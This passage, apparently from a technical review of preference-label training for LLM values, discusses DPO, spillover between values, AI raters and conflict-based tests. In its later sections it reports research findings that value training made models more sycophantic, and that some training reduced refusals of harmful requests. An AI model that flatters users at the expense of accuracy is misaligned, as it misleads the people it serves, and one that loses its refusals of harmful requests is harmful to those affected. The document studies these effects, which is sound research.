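A developer who does use a ranking has to check that the model applies it. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) offers a way to do this. Its constitution has 26 clauses covering ten values and says which value takes priority when two conflict. The main dataset has 259 requests that put two values in tension without naming them. Each request goes to a model twice, with the priority clause reversed the second time, and an AI judge scores how well the response preserves each value. The same test would work on a rater. If the label stays the same when the developer reverses the ranking, the rater isn't using the ranking to decide it.

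### Keeping the values apart

A developer can train a separate model on each value and combine the models or their scores later, instead of merging the labels. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* also describes "DPO soups", a method that averages the parameters of models trained on different objectives. The developer still has to choose the proportions, but can change them without collecting new labels or training again.

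Some researchers also avoid using the same pair for two values. Liu and colleagues built 49 single-value datasets by assigning pairs with an algorithm that favoured large margins and kept the datasets equal in size. They used 196,000 of the 275,377 relevant pairs. If the bakery pair had margins of 0.9 for benevolence and 0.6 for security, it would probably go to benevolence, and its security label would go unused. This method keeps contradictory labels for one pair out of the training data, which suited an experiment on single values, but it doesn't determine what an assistant should do about the bakery.

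*MAPES* (2026) uses UltraFeedback, a dataset with a score from 1 to 5 for each response on each of four values. It assigns a pair to the value on which the generally preferred response leads by the most, then trains a separate expert model on each value's pairs. The honesty expert is therefore never trained on a pair in which the more honest response lost overall. In those pairs, choosing the more honest response would have meant giving up something else, so the priorities behind the generic labels affect even the supposedly separate experts. Value-conditioned labels avoid this if the developer ignores the generic label when choosing pairs.

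Values can also be combined inside one model while it is answering. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026, *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*) located the attention heads (small components of a language model) whose activity best distinguished, for example, honest from dishonest answers. They then adjusted those heads in weighted combinations for several values. The values weren't fully separable, since suppressing the heads for harmlessness, helpfulness or honesty also affected the other two.

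A developer can label the same pair differently for different users by putting each user's value profile in the prompt. For example, the label for the bakery pair could be A for a user who prioritises benevolence and B for one who prioritises security. These labels don't contradict each other, because they belong to different prompts.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh's results suggest giving the model only the relevant part of a user's profile. The researchers rate each value's relevance to a request as 0, 0.5 or 1 and multiply it by the user's score for that value minus the user's average score. The prompt then names the two values with the highest results as priorities. Hedonism would get a relevance rating of 0 for the bakery question, however highly the user scores on it. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the rank correlation between users' values and those in the advice was 0.13 without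 a profile and 0.29 with all nineteen values in the prompt. It rose to 0.37 with only the selected values, and to 0.52 when the researchers also used small add-on models trained for each value. Using age, gender, ethnicity and politics instead gave 0.13, no better than giving no profile.

The method worked better for some users than others, and least well for those who put power or achievement first. It also represents only the person asking, so the friend with the bakery and the landlord have no profile in the system. Poole and Jahanbakhsh add that a value profile is sensitive personal data, and that anyone who has it can write messages that are more persuasive to the person it describes.

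### Whether to drop conflicted pairs

The simplest method is to drop every pair on which the values conflict, but the evidence about it looks contradictory. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) found that the performance of ordinary DPO on a whole dataset got severely worse as the share of conflicts rose, while selecting data by its separate preference labels kept performance steady. But *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that indiscriminately excluding conflicts can remove useful training data and make the model worse.

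The two findings are consistent because the training methods differ. Ordinary DPO trains only on which response won and which lost, not on whether the label concerned honesty or helpfulness, so labels that favour different responses contradict each other. Vu and colleagues compute a separate loss for each objective and combine the gradients with a method built for conflicting objectives, so the model can learn from both labels.

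An experiment on image generation supports this reading. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) compared ordinary DPO with a version that also tells the model which response won on each dimension. Ordinary DPO did 11.5 percent worse when trained only on conflicted pairs than when trained on a random sample. The conditioned version averaged 77.0 when trained only on conflicted pairs, while ordinary DPO averaged 66.7 when trained on the random sample. The conditioned version also did better than DPO trained on data with all conflicts removed. Automatic judges scored the images, so the size of the effect may not carry over to text.

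Filtering removed 82 percent of the data in that experiment, while Buyl and colleagues, using 21 principles, found conflicts in only 15 to 20 percent of theirs. One likely reason is that an automatic score nearly always favours one image, whereas GPT-4o could answer that a principle was irrelevant. Five unrelated criteria that never abstain would all agree on only one pair in 16.

Vu and colleagues also suggest a way to spend a limited labelling budget. Their method chooses which objectives to label for each pair, starting where the model's current preference seems furthest from the one the objective favours and a label would add new information. For the bakery pair, that could mean paying for the security label but not the benevolence one. With 1,800 labels, the method clearly beat random selection on PKU-SafeRLHF, which has two objectives. For the largest of the three models, the reward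 on the worse objective was 6.74, against 5.43 with random selection. On HelpSteer, which has five objectives, the average reward was 69.55, against 69.46 with random selection, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

A developer who has paid for value-conditioned labels has little reason to drop the pairs on which the values conflict, because the separate labels add the most there. Dropping those pairs makes sense mainly when the training method accepts only one label per pair, with no value named.

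### Conflicts that the rater creates

All these methods take the value labels as given, but an AI rater has to interpret each principle before applying it. Every label therefore already involves the judgement that was supposed to be needed only when principles conflict. A different rater might find different conflicts.

A single doubtful label can make principles appear to conflict, as in one of Buyl and colleagues' examples. In the conversation about rich and poor people, five principles, including human equality and human rights, favoured the response about inequality of opportunity. The only label favouring the other response was the doubtful one for "avoid professional advice". Without it, the pair would count as a consensus.

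Even a small error rate can produce many false conflicts. Suppose five principles rightly favour A and the other 16 are irrelevant. If the rater wrongly chooses B for 1 percent of irrelevant principles, and the mistakes are independent, 15 percent of such pairs will become false conflicts. Nobody knows GPT-4o's real error rate here, but it found conflicts in only about 15 to 20 percent of all pairs.

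Buyl and colleagues reply that researchers widely use GPT-4o to judge preferences, and that in earlier studies language models matched or surpassed people at annotation. They let GPT-4o abstain, averaged its answers over both response orders, and excluded cases where the order affected the result (0.7 percent on HH-RLHF and 3 percent on PKU-SafeRLHF). They concede that relying on GPT-4o could favour its perspective over the values people intended, and they leave the vagueness of principles outside the scope of their study.

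These precautions deal with unstable answers, but not with a misreading that GPT-4o repeats in both response orders. The measured conflict rate is therefore best treated as a property of the dataset, the principles and GPT-4o together. A developer can check how much the choice of rater matters by having a second model, from another company, label 300 of the same pairs for every value. With 21 values and both response orders, that takes 12,600 judgments. People can then read the pairs that only one of the models counts as conflicts, starting with those whose status depends on a single label.

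## Training on the labels and measuring what the model learned

A developer can train a model on the labels for one value and check whether it then follows that value more often. Liu and colleagues did this for 49 values on four models. They also measured how much training on one value changed each model's other values.

### One value per pair

Each value needed 4,000 pairs of its own. Assigning every pair to the value with the largest margin would have given common values more pairs than they needed and rare ones too few, so Liu and colleagues used minimum-cost matching. The cost of assigning a pair to a value is −1,000 times the pair's margin for that value, so a larger margin means a lower cost. A solver looks for the assignment with the lowest total cost that gives each value its 4,000 pairs.

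Here is an invented example with room for one pair per value:

| | Margin for benevolence | Margin for security |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery pair | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Second pair | 0.85 | 0.20 |

The bakery pair fits benevolence best, but assigning it there leaves security empty, because the second pair's relevance to security is below the 0.5 threshold. The total objective value is then −900. Assigning the bakery pair to security and the second pair to benevolence lowers the total to −1,450, so the solver selects that assignment.

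Liu and colleagues repeated the matching for different numbers of values and settled on 49. Larger datasets would have meant fewer values. They dropped the other 17 because too few pairs were relevant to them, not because those values were less important. They still tested every model on all 66 values to see whether training on one value changed the model's results on a dropped one.

The matching left 79,377 relevant pairs unused, 93 percent of them from two datasets, Community-Alignment and PKU-SafeRLHF. Most were probably relevant only to values that already had enough pairs. By contrast, the matching used 96 percent of the relevant pairs from UltraFeedback. Counting the sources for each value is useful because, if most of the pairs for one value come from a safety dataset, the model may also learn that dataset's tone.

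### Why the starting model had to be neutral

A base model, which has only learned to continue text, doesn't reliably answer requests. Developers normally fix this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example answers, but these examples can also teach values.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, fine-tuned the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model on each of two popular datasets and tracked its answers to political questions. Neither dataset was meant to teach a view on immigration, but both changed the model's answers about it. WildChat, which contains real conversations with a chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38. Alpaca, a set of synthetic tasks, hardly changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

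If Liu and colleagues had started from models like these, someone else's examples would have set the baseline for each value. Some of their base models also had no public fine-tuned version. They therefore sampled about 50,000 examples from Tulu 3, a public SFT collection, and used Qwen-3.6-27B to remove any that touched on one of the 66 values, which left 19,748. The filter kept 1,079 of 10,313 examples from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, and 1,098 of 1,117 maths problems from another source.

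The resulting models are neutral only on these 66 values, and only as judged by one AI rater. A developer improving an existing assistant will usually want to keep its values, but should still run the test on it before training, because the same labels can affect different starting models differently.

The four base models were Olmo-3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Qwen-3 with 8 and 30 billion. After the neutral SFT, Liu and colleagues used DPO to train a separate copy of each model on each value. One pass through 4,000 pairs in batches of 16 takes 250 updates.

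### A test built from conflicts

A model can look honest if it never has to give anything up to be honest. Liu and colleagues therefore used ConflictScope, which generates scenarios where two values support different actions. Qwen-3.6-27B wrote 20 scenarios for each of 2,029 pairs of values, and 11,188 remained after filtering. In each scenario, a simulated user writes to the model, and a judge scores how well the reply follows each value.

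In one scenario, a gardener in Charlotte has read contradictory advice about pruning roses before a frost and demands a clear yes or no. A confident answer would fit a value such as avoiding unnecessary hedging, while saying that it depends on local conditions would fit acknowledging uncertainty.

Generated tests need checking too. When the model writing the users' messages had to include a document, such as an essay, it sometimes put a refusal in the message instead. Liu and colleagues found 1,240 messages in which an AI had broken character in this or a similar way. They repaired 952 and dropped the rest.

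A model's adherence to a value is its average score, from 0 to 1, over all scenarios involving that value. If adherence is a before training and a′ afterwards, the steering score is:

- (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if adherence rises or stays the same
- (a′ − a) / a if it falls

If adherence to benevolence rises from 0.40 to 0.60, training has closed 0.20 of the 0.60 gap to full adherence, so the score is 0.33. If adherence falls from 0.40 to 0.20, the model has lost half of its initial adherence, so the score is −0.50.

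The original ConflictScope score divides by 1 − a in both cases, which exaggerates losses for a model that already follows a value closely. A fall from 0.95 to 0.65 would score −6.0, compared with −0.32 under the revised formula. Gains near the top still look large under the revised formula. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 scores 0.50, so a developer should also report the raw change.

The main weakness of this test is that Qwen-3.6-27B labelled the training pairs, wrote the scenarios and judged the replies. If it mistakes a polite tone for consideration towards third parties, it will label polite responses as considerate, the trained model will become more polite, and the judge will record the change as greater consideration. A judge from another company would help, as would having people score a sample of replies for each value.

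### How much the other values changed

For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DPO, Liu and colleagues compared four ways of calculating the score:

| Measure | Trained value, average | Other values, average size of change | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised score | 0.33 | 0.18 | −0.79 |
| Revised score, with each reply judged yes or no | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.92 |
| Original ConflictScope score | 0.33 | 0.38 | −6.20 |
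| Raw change in adherence | 0.17 | 0.10 | −0.70 |

On average, then, training closed a third of the gap for the value it targeted. The 0.18 for the other values must be an average of absolute changes, which counts rises and falls alike, so it doesn't show whether those values mostly improved or got worse. Liu and colleagues call it a magnitude and explain that strongly negative results raise it to 0.38 under the original score, whereas negative results would lower a signed average.

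Spillover was substantial, since the other values changed by a little over half as much as the trained one. The test's design explains little of this spillover. Each value appears in about 339 scenarios on average, and only five or six of those set it against any particular other value. When training on honesty changes a model's score for tact, nearly all the evidence comes from scenarios that don't involve honesty. Some of the change could still come from preference training in general, because the comparison is with a model that had no DPO. A copy trained on 4,000 pairs with generic labels would be a useful control.

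The four models trained with DPO had similar patterns of spillover, with a rank correlation between 0.89 and 0.93 for the spillover scores of any two. The correlation fell to between 0.58 and 0.69 when one model was trained with DPO and the other with SFT on generated answers. The training method and its data therefore seem to matter more than the choice of model. The shared judge may have raised all these correlations.

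### Predicting spillover

Liu and colleagues used a standard language model for comparing texts to measure how similar the values' definitions were. This similarity had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with spillover, the effect that training on one value has on others, so reading a list of values is a poor way to guess which ones will change together.

The similarity between two values inside the model was a better predictor of how training on one would affect the other. For each value, Liu and colleagues had the base model write some responses that supported it and others that opposed it. They averaged the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) over each group and subtracted one average from the other. The more similar the resulting differences were for two values, the more training on one tended to raise the other, with a rank correlation of 0.45.

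That still leaves most of the variation unexplained. No method based on similarity could reach 1, because similarity is the same in both directions and spillover isn't. For example, training on honesty may reduce tact more than training on tact reduces honesty. Liu and colleagues estimate the ceiling at 0.89. The method is useful for choosing which values to test first, but it can't replace testing them.

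Similarity of activations also helped predict what happens when a model learns several values together. Liu and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen model on 64 different sets of six values. They then put a reply that went against those values into a conversation, had the user ask for more, and checked whether the model returned to its values. Models trained on sets with more similar activations returned to their values more often, with a correlation of 0.43. The correlation for similarity of definitions was 0.12, which could easily be chance. This may be because, in a set of values with similar activations, the training pairs for each value also help train the others.

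### Why training on one value changes others

A value-conditioned label restricts what the rater considers, but it doesn't restrict what the model learns. For each pair, DPO minimises

−log sigmoid(β × (w − l))

Here w and l are the changes in the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses relative to the reference model, and β is a constant, 0.1 in these runs. At the start of training, w and l are both 0 and the loss is 0.69. If w rises to 3 and l falls to −2, the loss falls to 0.47.

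The value doesn't appear in this formula. A response's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of all its tokens, so every difference between the two responses can affect training. In the bakery pair, the response chosen for benevolence also recommends a financial risk and urges the user to act at once. Under the rubric, the rater should ignore both features, but DPO trains on the whole response. If the chosen responses in many of the 4,000 benevolence pairs are also riskier, the model will probably learn to recommend risks.

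Using each pair for only one value doesn't prevent this, because a pair assigned to benevolence can still differ in security.

A developer who has labelled the pairs for every value can look for such patterns before training and balance them the same way as length. If the more benevolent response is less secure in 1,200 pairs and more secure in 400, randomly dropping 800 of the 1,200 removes the overall lean towards insecure advice. None of the five predictors Liu and colleagues compared uses these overlapping labels, so it is unknown how well the labels predict spillover.

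Balanced data may not be enough to prevent spillover between values, because some values share parts of the model. Ma and colleagues, for example, linked honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness to overlapping attention heads. Some spillover is harmless, and a developer may be glad if training on honest feedback also makes a model admit uncertainty.

### Pairs need to differ in the value

Training can also fail to teach a value if the responses hardly differ in it. Bhatia and colleagues trained their fine-tuned models further on the original labels of UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and found that the models mostly kept the political stances they had after SFT. With DPO on UltraFeedback, the probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.02 and the probability of opposing it by 0.10. But SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, raised support for climate action by 0.27.

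They attribute the small changes to a small value gap, meaning the chosen and rejected responses usually took similar stances and differed mainly in style, such as length or tone. To test this, they had a model write one supporting and one opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. When the supporting response was always preferred, DPO shifted the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's stance on immigration by 0.53 towards support.

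The result also depended on the training method. With the same pairs, SimPO shifted the stance by 0.15, while PPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses a reward model, didn't shift it. When the opposing response was preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward that side, because the model rarely took it after SFT. Correct value-conditioned labels can therefore have little effect if the training method keeps the model close to where it started.

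Another reason generic labels change values so little may be that their effects largely cancel out. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) reports 66,509 pairs in four public preference datasets in which only one response expressed empathy. The generic label favoured the empathetic response in 31,157 of them and the other response in 35,352. Training on those labels therefore pushes a model towards empathy about as often as away from it.

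Value-conditioned labels remove this problem, because the more empathetic response is always the chosen one. But they don't widen the difference between the responses, and a pair can pass the margin threshold because of one extra sentence. In such a pair, differences in length or tone may influence the model more than the value does. If training has little effect, a developer can check whether the chosen and rejected responses are too alike and replace some of the pairs with generated pairs that contrast more sharply.

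### Side effects of training on good values

Arora and colleagues trained eight models with DPO on each of 15 values, including honesty, empathy and privacy. A small Mistral model had listed the values expressed in every response. If only one response in a pair expressed the value, it became the chosen response, even if the original label had rejected it.

These labels were less reliable for some values than for others. When three people checked 100 of the chosen responses for each value, at least one saw the intended value in 84 percent of the honesty responses but only 38 percent of the empathy responses. Arora and colleagues suggest that people expect some empathy from every chatbot and notice it only when there is more than usual.

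Related values also shifted together. Models trained on creativity often expressed innovation, and those trained on justice often expressed fairness. Some of this may only reflect word choice. The Mistral model that built the datasets also listed the values in the test answers, and it might label the same quality "creativity" in one answer and "innovation" in another.

The side effects on tone, which a different AI judge measured, are more worrying. The trained models showed more empathy and validated users more than the originals did, whichever value they were trained on. In the 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, training on open-mindedness produced the most empathy and emotional language, and training on humour made the model more likely to speak as if it had a body.

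Arora and colleagues conclude that value training makes models more sycophantic (inclined to please users at the expense of accuracy), but their evidence is indirect. A reply can acknowledge someone's feelings and still tell them they are wrong, and the models' scores on general knowledge and maths tests hardly changed. The paper cites more direct evidence from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), who trained several models to be warmer and found more sycophancy and more factual errors.

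Models also refused harmful requests more often after training on empathy, honesty, legality or privacy, and less often after training on violence or deception. Training on creativity reduced refusals even more than training on violence did. A developer who trains an assistant to be more creative should therefore repeat the safety tests afterwards, even though nothing in the definition of creativity concerns safety.

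But for the refusal results and the detailed results on tone, these models also had a system prompt telling them to express the value they were trained on. The side effects therefore reflect the training and the prompt together, and the prompt may have caused many of them.

### Generated answers and prompts

Liu and colleagues also trained the base models with SFT on the 5,000 answers they had generated for each value. Across the four models and both methods, the average score on the trained value ranged from 0.26 to 0.42, so training on generated answers changed the target value by a broadly similar amount to training on labelled pairs. The generated answers also covered all 66 values, including the 17 without enough pairs. However, Qwen-3.6-27B both wrote these answers and judged the results, which could favour SFT.

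Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, found a much larger difference between the methods. They tried to weaken a given Schwartz value in three models. For SFT, they trained the models to give statements of that value the lowest rating on a questionnaire. For DPO, they paired each statement with a generated opposite and marked the opposite as preferred. They then asked the models to judge who was in the wrong in personal conflicts posted on Reddit, and measured how far the answers shifted in the expected direction.

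| Model | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | 5.08% | 1.13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.58% | −3.59% |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.50% | 0.29% |

This is only weak evidence against value-conditioned labels, because the DPO pairs were short statements about values rather than two answers to a user's request. SFT didn't work for every value either. When conformity was the target, all three models moved slightly in the wrong direction.

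The cheapest alternative is to ask for the value in a prompt. Arora and colleagues compared prompting with training by having models write about political issues and counting how often the target value appeared, averaged over the 15 values:

| Model | Neither | Prompt only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, base | 1.6% | 1.9% | 10.5% | 26.2% |
| Llama 3.1, after SFT | 3.0% | 33.8% | 4.1% | 38.2% |
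| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 2.8% | 42.9% | 4.5% | 48.8% |
| OLMo 2, instruction-tuned | 2.7% | 53.8% | 3.9% | 56.4% |

For models that could already follow instructions, prompting had a much larger effect than training, which added only a few points on top of the prompt. The base model hardly responded to the prompt alone. The small effect of training was partly due to the settings. When prompting and training were combined, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the average for honesty across all the models from 25 to 59 percent.

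The comparison is also biased toward prompting. The prompt told the model to express the value explicitly, and the Mistral model that counted values may have counted responses that only named it. A fairer test would give the prompted and trained models the same conflict scenarios and have a judge score what they recommend.
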